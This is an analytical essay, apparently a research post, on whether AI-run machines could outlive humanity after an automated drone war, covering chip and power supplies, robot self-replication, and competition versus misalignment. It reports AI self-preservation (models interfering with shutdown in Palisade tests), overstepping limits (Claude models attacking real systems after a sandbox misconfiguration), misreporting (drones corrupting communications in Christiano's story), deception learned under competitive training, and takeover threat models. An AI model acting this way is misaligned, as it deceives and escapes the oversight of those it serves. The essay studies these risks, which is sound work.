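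The NASA report also gives a reason to think the machines might succeed. It describes a row of robots that are each complete except for one fuse. The first robot "reproduces" by plugging a fuse into its neighbour, which is easy because the neighbour is already almost finished. Machines surrounded by abandoned cars, warehouses and factories would be closer to this case than to starting from lunar soil, because many of the parts they needed would already exist. They might therefore do well at first by scavenging, and worse as the useful wreckage ran out.

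### A million robots and ten million chips

Suppose a million robots survive and each lasts five years. To keep the fleet at full size, the machines have to build 200,000 replacements a year. If each robot contains ten chips that the machines can't make, the replacements use 2 million chips a year, and a stock of ten million runs out after five years. If the robots' ages are evenly spread, the fleet then shrinks by 200,000 a year, and the last robot stops in year ten.

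Reusing chips from worn-out robots would help:

years of supply = stock × robot lifetime / (robots × chips per robot × (1 − share reused))

If 60% of the old chips still work, the stock lasts 12.5 years. If the machines also use only 100,000 robots, it would last 125 years, though the chips themselves would probably fail before then. If the machines can't make chips, growing would use up the stock sooner. To double the original fleet in the first year, they would need at least 12 million additional chips and would run out before the year ended.

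Ten million is also a small number of chips. A modern car can contain more than a thousand, so ten thousand cars could hold as many as the stock in the example. Most of those chips would be the wrong kind, and some run only software that their manufacturer has approved. Even so, a small fleet with good repair skills and time to search might find enough chips to keep running for decades.

The supply of working batteries could run out sooner. Lithium-ion cells deteriorate even on a shelf, and most would be in poor condition after 10 to 15 years. Machines plugged into a power cable could do without batteries, but drones couldn't.

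Voyager 1 has worked since 1977 without anybody touching it, which shows how long electronics can last. In a sense it has good matter closure, because it uses almost no replacement parts. But its information closure is poor, because engineers on Earth have repeatedly adjusted its software, and in 2024 they had to move some of it away from a failed memory chip.

### How long the power would last

Electricity would probably fail long before the supply of chips did. A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, and although software does much of this balancing, people deliver the fuel and deal with faults.

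The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails* estimates that most North American hydroelectric plants in good condition would run unattended for days or weeks, because their fuel is the water behind the dam, and that gas turbines would run for as long as the pipeline kept up its pressure. Survivalist Pro, a website about preparing for disasters, estimates that fossil fuel plants would run for 24 hours or less without new deliveries. These are rough estimates, and no country has tested them by leaving its power plants unstaffed.

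The grid could fail before most plants ran out of fuel, because losing one plant strains the others. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds on 28 April 2025. Operators restored most of it by the next morning, using hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco. Without them, the power would have stayed off unless software could have restarted the grid.

A blackout then stops other services power plants depend on. Filling stations can't pump fuel, and ports can't unload ships, as *The consequences of large scale blackouts* describes. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) warns of the same kind of cascade when too many essential workers fall ill, and suggests housing some of them at their workplaces. Robots kept at a power plant would already have the advantage of being on site, if they could do the work.

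Data centres usually have backup batteries for a few minutes and diesel for one to three days. The computers could last much longer if they had power and cooling. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it for two years, though a cable from the shore supplied its power. The servers failed about an eighth as often as similar ones on land, partly because the container held dry nitrogen and nobody bumped into them.

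*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that software can't make up for a lack of electricity or cooling, and that large AI systems rely on thousands of processors working in step. These requirements matter most for training. When Meta trained a language model on 16,384 processors in 2024, unexpected problems interrupted the work about every three hours. A finished model can often run on a single server. A server drawing 12 kilowatts would need about 200 solar panels, as many as on a dozen houses, plus batteries for the night. Solar panels often last 25 years or more, but most home systems switch off when the grid fails, so a robot would have to rewire them.

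A few isolated sites with sunlight or a small dam therefore seem more likely to keep an AI system running than giant data centres, which would be obvious targets in a total war. Large transformers would also be obvious targets, and manufacturers can take two years or more to deliver new ones even in peacetime. Even undramatic damage can keep a power plant shut for a long time. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) reports that the North Anna nuclear power station stayed shut for more than ten weeks after an earthquake in Virginia in 2011, and that station had a full staff. If the war was nuclear, soot would also dim the sunlight for years, so the small solar sites would need more panels.

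### How fast robots could build robots

If machines could do every job, growth could be very fast. Suppose 100 tonnes of machines can make 90 tonnes of new machines a year while 10 tonnes wear out. If all output goes into expansion and new machines start work at once, the stock doubles in about ten months. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate for an economy with many industries that supply each other.

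Binder applied the method to American data on 398 industries, adding the cost of the robots and computing that would replace workers. With factories running at the rate they could sustain in a national emergency, the economy would double in about ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories ran at their usual rate, it would take just over two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets production methods change, which shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

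*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, also predicts self-sustaining industrial growth once human-level AI and dextrous robots can replace almost all skilled labour. According to the paper, the two main barriers to such robots are teaching them to move as flexibly as people and making them cheaply, and people would have to help build the first sophisticated ones, perhaps with AI systems designing the robots and managing the workers.

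These estimates assume that closure has already happened. They show how fast a complete machine economy could grow, but give little evidence about whether an incomplete one could survive. Readers of Binder's calculation argued about chips. He doubts that chips would slow growth much, because chip factories make up a small part of all the capital an economy needs. That reasoning works if the factories exist and the question is how much to spend on more of them. If a war had destroyed them, their small share of capital would not mean that the economy could manage without them.

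The same problem affects Binder's answer about jobs that machines can't do. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers from the other 19 could switch to that task. With no people, nobody could do the task, and production would stop if it was essential.

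Binder doesn't think today's AI systems are close to doing everything people can. Even if they were, he writes, the factories and machines for automated production would still have to be built. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and overall production would take several years.

Freitas and Zachary mention that the Japanese company FANUC planned to open a plant in 1980 where robots would make other robots, with only 100 supervisory staff. FANUC later ran parts of its production without supervision for up to 30 days at a time, but people still maintained the machines and other companies supplied the materials. More than 40 years after the plant's planned opening, factories where robots make robots are still part of an economy that people run.

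Factories worldwide had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024. Most are arms that stay in one place and repeat a programmed movement, so they would be little use for repairing a power line. Newer robots are more flexible. Binder mentions some that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree that costs around $13,500. The surviving machines of 2026 could keep running for a while and perhaps make a few repairs, but they are not close to being able to restart a chip factory.

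### Would the survivors try?

The commenter who proposed the scenario expected that at least a few curious drones would notice the danger and act. One argument for this comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who reasoned in 2008 that a system pursuing almost any goal will usually have a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve much once it stops.

Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible, one a day for up to 1,000 days, and its power supply will fail in three days. It will deliver three parcels if it carries on as usual, but 900 if it first spends 100 days securing a new supply from a generator it can reach in time. It could choose the generator without fearing death, because doing so lets it deliver more parcels.

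The argument requires a system that looks far enough ahead, and most drones don't. In reinforcement learning, developers usually make later rewards count for less. If each step reduces a reward's value by 0.1% and the drone makes ten decisions a second, a reward ten minutes away counts for about 0.25% of its full value. Training of this kind can teach a drone to avoid a wall, but it gives the drone almost no incentive to secure next year's electricity. Curiosity wouldn't change this unless the drone could also plan months ahead.

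Language models are better candidates because they can reason about power stations and spare parts. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with their shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes after being told to allow the shutdown. Critics suggested that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Clearer instructions greatly reduced the behaviour, though not in every model.

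Tests like these are only loosely related to the scenario. In a test, the model is responding to people who are about to switch it off, and it can resist with a few commands. After a collapse, nobody would be trying to switch it off, and staying on would take years of physical work. A model that resisted shutdown in every test could still do nothing when its data centre's diesel ran low, because nothing had prompted it to act.

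Standing orders seem a more likely motive than a drive to survive. An electricity company might give an AI agent the job of keeping the grid running and let it act on alarms by itself. If its operators died, the agent would keep responding as long as it had power. An army might likewise order its systems to keep drones ready whatever happened. Such orders would be enough to make these systems try to run part of an economy.

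The proposed link between drones and language models is technically plausible. Binder notes that language models already control robot arms and fly drones. A drone could send a description of its surroundings, and the model could return a plan for the drone's own controller to carry out. The link needs a working radio network, a server within reach and permission to connect. That permission could lapse, because secure connections often depend on digital certificates that expire. Certificates for public websites now last at most 200 days. If no system could renew the certificates the link relied on, the drones and the model might both still work but be unable to exchange data.

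### Could they manage?

AI agents have become much better at long tasks. In November 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a success rate of 50%. The length of these tasks has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months.

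But the tasks are largely in software, where a failed attempt usually does little harm and can be repeated. If a job consists of ten such tasks and the agent gets only one try at each, it succeeds about once in a thousand times. With unlimited tries, it needs about 20 attempts in total. Repairing a power grid falls between these two cases, because a robot can try again to tighten a bolt but may not have a spare transformer if it ruins the first.

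The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures the percentage they complete at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This rapid progress suggests that a lack of general knowledge or planning skill is a temporary obstacle. However, all of the work is done on a computer, and a client describes what each project requires.

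A business needs an agent that decides what to do next. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude found suppliers and answered customers, but it sold items at a loss, gave away discounts and lost money overall. Newer models did better later that year. Binder wrote in August 2026 that watching Claude run a small store was still a bit like watching a child run a lemonade stand. People also restocked the shelves in Anthropic's shop, so even a perfect AI manager would have needed people to do the physical work.

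A machine economy would require many agents to divide up the work. In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera placed groups of up to about a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft, where they took on specialised roles and followed and changed shared rules. Altera noted as a limitation that the agents lacked drives such as survival and curiosity. Tools are also very easy to replace in Minecraft, where a player can make a new pickaxe from a few sticks and stones. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that agents can organise themselves, but almost no evidence that they could maintain industrial equipment such as a refinery.

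The machines' skills might also stop improving after a collapse, because nobody would be training new models unless the machines did. If they didn't, they would have only the abilities they had when the war began, so a war in 2026 would leave much less capable machines than one in 2030.

People might be the best source of skills the machines lack. Even a severe collapse would probably leave millions of people alive, including some electricians and mechanics. An AI system with a working power supply could offer them electricity, medical advice or protection in exchange for repairs. Keeping a small economy going this way would be far easier than automating everything, but the economy would still depend on people.

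### Infrastructure before the war

Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI can't safely get rid of humanity until robots can maintain its power supply and make its chips. Otherwise it would soon stop working. If this is right, an AI planning a takeover would wait, and people would have some time to notice the robots and respond.

This protection wouldn't apply to a drone war. Nobody in the scenario is planning for machines to outlive people, so the war could begin long before the machines were able to survive without them. A lack of robotic infrastructure would reduce the machines' chances of survival, but it wouldn't make the war less likely.

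People might have built the infrastructure for their own reasons by then. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that people would probably do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because doing so would be profitable. It estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. No copy would need to be a superintelligence. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, private companies own fleets of robots that mine and manufacture enough to keep producing more robots.

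Governments would also have a military reason to build such industries. Binder points out that a state with an automated economy could produce weapons without defence workers, and that if output doubled every year, a two-year lead would give it four times a rival's production. A government expecting a long war might also want its own chip factories and mines, even at a high price. With these, it would have close to the smallest economy that machines need.

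An enemy would have just as strong a reason to destroy it. Chip factories are large, fragile and hard to hide. Scattering or burying them would protect them from some attacks, but they would still need power, water and deliveries from elsewhere. Several complete sets of factories in different places would be safer but would take longer to build. On Binder's timetable, even one set would not be ready until several years after AI could do all human work, so in a war before then the machines would depend on what people had left behind.

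## How much depends on competition and how much on misaligned goals

A war between obedient machines could kill most of humanity, but the machines would then have no reason of their own to outlive their owners. Competition and misaligned goals therefore matter at different points in the drone scenario. One way to separate their effects is to work through the scenario with and without each one.

### Four versions of the scenario

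None of the machines in the table is a superintelligence. Strong competition means that a state expects to lose a war if it keeps its weapons under closer human control than its rivals do. Weak competition means that it can be cautious without expecting to lose, perhaps because treaties work or because more autonomous weapons aren't much better. "Misaligned" means that a noticeable share of the machines have aims their operators don't want.

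| | Intent-aligned machines | Misaligned machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong competition** | All six links can hold, but the surviving machines only carry out old orders | All six links can hold, and surviving machines may act on aims of their own |
| **Weak competition** | The sequence usually stops at the third link | The sequence usually stops at the third link, unless the machines can hide their aims for a long time |

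If competition is strong and the machines are aligned, states hand the fighting over to them because they fear each other, and armies keep buying whichever drones hit the most targets. A border incident crosses a red line, both fleets respond as programmed, and the war becomes nuclear. Billions of people starve, although no drone has disobeyed an order. Some machines then keep a power station running under a standing order. They may protect themselves, since a broken machine can't carry out its orders, but they stop if someone with authority tells them to. If everyone with that authority is dead, the surviving people may have no way to stop the machines, so people can lose control even of fully obedient machines.

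If competition is weak and the machines are aligned, armies still use drones, but a commander can insist on approving each attack without losing the war. Leaders have time to talk after a border incident. A nuclear war could still happen, as it could have in 1962, but drones would add little to the risk.

If competition is weak and the machines are misaligned, an army that finds a fault can ground its fleet for a year. Some faults will go unnoticed, and a drone might attack the wrong country, but a government that doesn't fear falling behind has less reason to treat an accident as the start of a war. A catastrophe would probably require machines that could deceive examiners who have time to test them thoroughly, and then overpower people, which is close to the misaligned superintelligence that the drone scenario is meant to exclude.

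When competition and misaligned goals are both present, a misaligned drone may start a war that nobody ordered, or fight on after a ceasefire. After the collapse, machines may collect batteries and spare parts for their own purposes and resist survivors who try to switch them off. But misaligned goals can also delay the loss of human control, because an army won't give much of the fighting to drones that ignore orders in exercises, and it will stop buying a design that attacks its own side. The most dangerous faults appear only in a real war, and a state rushing to deploy its drones is the least likely to find them in time.

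Rivals could also differ in how well they control their machines, so a state with reliable drones could face a neighbour whose government has lost control of its drones. In a discussion of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how AI could go wrong gradually, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined AI systems and their robot armies taking over the United States and China while Japan's robot army stayed under human control.

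### Dividing the blame

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from a joint project, can measure how much each cause adds to the risk. Starting with neither cause, one adds competition and misaligned goals one at a time, records how much each raises the risk, and averages each cause's increase over the two possible orders. The probabilities below are invented.

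| Causes present | Population collapse | Collapse, after which machines act for their own survival |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 0% |
| Strong competition only | 6% | 0% |
| Misaligned goals only | 2% | 1% |
| Both | 10% | 5% |

Competition raises the risk of collapse from 1% to 6% when added before misaligned goals and from 2% to 10% when added after them, an average increase of 6.5 percentage points. Misaligned goals add 1 point when added first and 4 when added second, an average of 2.5, so competition accounts for about 72% of the total increase. For the risk that machines act for their own survival, competition adds 0 or 4 points and misaligned goals add 1 or 5, so misaligned goals account for 60% of the increase.

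Nobody knows the real probabilities, and different invented numbers would give different shares. But the example shows why "how much is due to competition?" has no single answer. Competition's share of the blame for the deaths can differ from its share for what the machines do afterwards. A government also can't tell from these shares which of the two causes would be easier to remove.

### Wrong goals, recklessness and harmful orders

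The entries in the column for aligned machines depend on what "misaligned" means, and people use the word for very different behaviour. Suppose a general orders a drone to destroy an ammunition depot next to a town.

- **Wrong goal:** the drone's training rewarded confirmed hits, so it bombs a truck that is already wrecked because the video will look convincing.
- **Recklessness:** the drone destroys the depot, as ordered, and disregards signs that families are sheltering inside.
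- **Harmful order:** the general orders the drone to destroy the town, and it does.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a war game in which drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications coming out of it to make everything look fine. The drones have the wrong goal because their training rewarded good reports, which usually but not always meant that the city was safe.

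In a recent example of recklessness, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, attributes the misconfiguration to an outside testing partner. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment.

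Breaking into systems was the assigned task, so no hidden aim is needed to explain what happened. Part of it could have been an honest mistake, since the instructions were false. But it was reckless to continue after evidence appeared that the instructions were wrong.

These cases don't show how common recklessness is. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first automated search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, and a search of 481 million found no others. But in most of those transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to attack a real system by mistake. An army would have more reason to worry, because it trains controllers in simulators and rehearses with exercises. After fighting a thousand simulated wars, a planning system might discount evidence that the next one was real.

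Obedience to harmful orders is a different problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who tried to use Claude for purposes including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. A perfectly obedient model would have helped all of them. AI companies therefore train their models to refuse some requests, which protects other people by making the models less intent-aligned with those users. An army could buy drones that refuse to attack cities, but a general might regard a refusal as a defect, and an enemy would look for ways to trigger refusals.

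Better testing could reduce both wrong goals and recklessness, and armies have reason to pay for it when failures harm their own soldiers. But testing doesn't prevent harmful orders, and more reliable drones might even make a general readier to give one, because the attack would be more likely to succeed.

Alignment is also a matter of degree. If each of 10,000 drones independently had a 99.99% chance of obeying its orders during a crisis, the chance that all of them obeyed would be 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. So a fleet can be very well aligned by ordinary standards and still include a drone that crosses a border against orders.

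### Is a drive to explore a misaligned goal?

One objection is that the commenter's drones are already misaligned because they are curious. Generals want drones to find and destroy targets, not to seek novelty for its own sake, so a curious drone has an aim its operators never had.

Suppose a drone still receives its novelty reward in the field, at a weight of 0.01. Reaching the target earns it 1 point. A 60-step detour through a burning factory, with a novelty reward of 2 per step, earns it 60 × 2 × 0.01 = 1.2 points. If its battery allows only one, its training favours the detour, even though no general would have asked for that.

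The reply is that the army chose curiosity because it won battles. Drones that explored found more targets, and commanders accepted that some flights would be wasted. On this view, the detour is a known drawback of a useful design that the operators chose.

The reply works only while there is a war to win, because choosing a reward for its effects in battle isn't the same as wanting all its effects. A better test is whether the operators would still want the drone to explore in its current situation. They would on a scouting flight, but probably not if the drone were using up a hospital's last batteries after the war to look at unfamiliar ruins. So the same drive can be aligned during the early links and misaligned during the last one.

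The dispute hardly matters for the controllers that researchers have flown so far, because those controllers stopped receiving the reward when training ended. Even a drone that stayed curious after training wouldn't necessarily try to survive. It would need an additional aim, or enough foresight to see that it can't explore without power.

If armies selected a drive that later turned harmful, competition would have produced the misaligned goal. The two causes would then be linked, and ending the competition early enough would also prevent some of the misalignment.

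### If alignment is solved and rivalry is not

People who have thought about this for years disagree about whether humans could still lose control if machines were obedient but states were hostile. Critch (2021) gives the best-known argument that they could, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whichever people or machines carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Someone who stops to look in a shop window catches up, different people lead at different times, and the group still arrives.

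His main story applies this to companies. In one version they automate management first, and in another they start with engineering. In both, companies that automate less fall behind, until a network of automated companies trades and builds without people and uses up the land, water and air that people need. His war story also has two versions. Two countries watch each other's weapons, and a false alarm sets off a war that kills everyone, with retaliation carried out automatically by machines in one version and by human officers following standing instructions in the other. He also mentions a slow world war, very close to the drone scenario, in which both sides "reluctantly" build ever more lethal robots to target each other's citizens until nobody is left.

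Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems might not be enough to stop such a process, and that people would also have to change the conditions driving it. He considers both kinds of work valuable and arguably necessary. In the discussion of the post, he put the chance that rival cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at most about 3%.

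The false-alarm story is weaker evidence than it looks. The human officers produce the same result as the machines because Critch assumes they follow their instructions, whereas in 1983 Petrov reported his warning as false. But the story does show that putting a person in the loop achieves little if that person has orders to act as a machine would.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that people could lose control without a war. In its account, states and companies have served people partly because they needed them as soldiers, taxpayers, workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and votes and wages give people less influence. A government funded by automated industry would resemble one funded by oil, which can often ignore its citizens. Companies that no longer needed workers could also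 use their wealth to change the laws. All of this could happen even if nobody seized power and every AI system followed its owner's instructions.

If alignment were solved but rivalry continued, Kulveit and colleagues would therefore expect people to become steadily less important, whether or not a war broke out. Their argument supports the steps in which states hand over control, and it helps explain why nobody might take that control back. It gives less reason to expect mass death within a few years, because an automated economy could feed people cheaply even if they had no power.

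Christiano objected that Critch's stories describe ordinary misalignment. An AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would warn them that the company was helping to destroy the air they breathe. If food ran short, machines that served people would put as much effort into farms as into factories. So he expected well-aligned AI to help people see a ruinous competition coming and negotiate a way out.

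Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost very little. In his example, a person saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. He estimated that their share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is about a third. The calculation assumes that nobody uses an economic lead to attack. Christiano named war between faster-growing and slower-growing blocs as one of the most likely ways for such competition to do harm.

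Critch answered that company boards might tell the AI executive to stop consulting them because meetings slowed the company down. Each board would wish the others would stop doing this, but would put its own company at a disadvantage by stopping alone. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. Their disagreement is therefore partly about the word "misalignment", since Critch counts such a system as somewhat aligned.

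Shulman extended Christiano's argument to governments. Honest and capable AI advisers would tell the leaders of every major power that an uncontrolled race was likely to kill them too. Only a few powers lead in AI, so they could bargain with each other and force smaller competitors to comply. He accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought it unlikely.

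Good advice would help more in some kinds of race than in others. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by delegating whether or not its rival does, so an adviser who cared only about that state's interests would recommend delegating. If both states followed such advice, they would end up worse off than if both had held back, even though their advisers were perfectly aligned. The advisers could prevent this only if they could arrange an enforceable agreement. Advisers could do much more in a trust dilemma, where each state prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back. They could explain the dangers of delegating, design inspections and give each side better reasons to trust the other. But each adviser would also have a reason to mislead the rival state's adviser.

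Leaders would also have to listen. Stalin dismissed many warnings of the German attack in 1941. Advisers can also be sincere and wrong. Another participant in the discussion imagined AI systems that persuade their governments, in good faith, to adopt hair-trigger threats, with leaders going along because the systems have been right about so much else. Shulman found it implausible that a system good enough to be given such power would predict the result so badly. Today's language models don't justify much confidence on this point, since Jensen and colleagues found that a model often gave different answers to the same crisis question.

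Rivalry also matters in Christiano's own failure story. Americans can see that they no longer understand their automated economy and army, but they can't stop alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Competition keeps people using the automated systems, but the final disaster happens because those systems are misaligned and disable the sensors that would have reported a problem. On Christiano's view, solving alignment would therefore prevent this disaster, while Critch thinks the same rivalry could still lead to one by another route.

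### Training machines to win

Competition may also make machines misaligned. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 products. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two pitches. The researchers then trained the model only on the pitch that most customers preferred. In another version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

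GPT-4o then compared messages about new products, candidates and stories with the original descriptions to look for falsehoods and other harmful content. The table shows four results from the version with comments. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
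| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, training increased harmful content in 18 of the 20 comparisons, which covered both models, both training methods and five kinds of harm. The gains in persuasion also carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

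Some of the paper's percentages make the effects look more dramatic than they are. The largest, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. In the run with the 14.0% rise, sales grew by 5.9%. The Llama model won more often on social media while making fewer false claims, so competitive success doesn't always come with more dishonesty.

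It is also debatable how much competition the experiment involved. The pitches in each training comparison came from the same model, and no rival company reacted to them. A monopolist that trained a model to please customers might get the same falsehoods. The experiment is therefore better evidence that selecting for success can spoil good behaviour than that fear of a rival does so. To that extent it fits Hendrycks's argument about selection, but the models learned to mislead customers, not to preserve themselves.

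*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an older experiment that did involve rivals that learned from each other. Two agents collected apples in a simple video game, and each apple earned a point. An agent could also fire a beam that removed the other from the game for a while, but this earned no points directly. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to attack when apples were scarce. Nobody had given them aggression as a goal, but it helped them collect more of the scarce apples.

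Both experiments are very different from war. The closest military parallel is probably Ukraine's scheme that awards points for hits, in which specialists check each strike on video. If engineers trained a drone's software on whatever the specialists accepted, it might learn to choose targets that looked good on video over targets that mattered. El and Zou also cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples behaved badly in other areas. If the same happened to military software, a small distortion caused by the scoring rules might spread to the software's other behavior.

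### When war makes misalignment more likely

War could also increase the use of systems that are already misaligned. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers come within a factor of ten of great-power war as a source of catastrophic risk. They argue that these smaller wars make great-power war and catastrophic terrorism more likely. They describe their argument about loss of control as their most speculative, and they don't attach numbers to it.

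A war could contribute to a loss of human control in several ways. A government that is losing has less time to test an AI system and may use one that it would have rejected in peacetime. It may also give the system more information and authority, especially if the war has killed or driven away the officials who used to make decisions. If something then goes wrong, outsiders may not see it, and they may be unable to tell whether AI was responsible or to reach the computers through a war zone. Several AI systems could also interact in harmful ways that nobody would find by examining each one separately.

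Kempkey and colleagues suggest that war could raise both the probability that somebody deploys a misaligned system and the harm it does once deployed. The two effects would then multiply:

expected harm = probability of deployment × harm if deployed

Suppose that in peacetime misaligned systems have a 2% chance of causing 10 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.2 units. If war tripled the probability to 6% and quadrupled the harm to 40 units, the expected harm would be 2.4 units, or 12 times as much. If no system were misaligned, the result would be zero however fierce the war, because the calculation counts only the harm that misaligned systems do and leaves out the deaths that obedient drones cause.

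The argument assumes that safety slows a system down or makes it less useful, which may not be true. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a government at war might prefer a predictable weapon, because it could lose the war if the weapon failed. Some evidence from Ukraine supports this. Soldiers there lost interest in AI-guided drones in 2024 when cheap kits performed badly. AI could also help an overstretched government keep better records and supervise more closely, and satellite images make it harder to hide what happens in a war zone.

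The argument also depends on the people fighting smaller wars having AI systems capable enough to escape control. So far, mostly human skill has spread from one conflict to another. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023, without needing advanced AI. Great powers already have access to the most capable models, so for them the argument depends more on how much caution they would give up under pressure. The Ukrainian soldiers could reject the bad kits because they saw the drones miss, but an army would get no such warning from a system that performed well for months and failed only in an unusual crisis.
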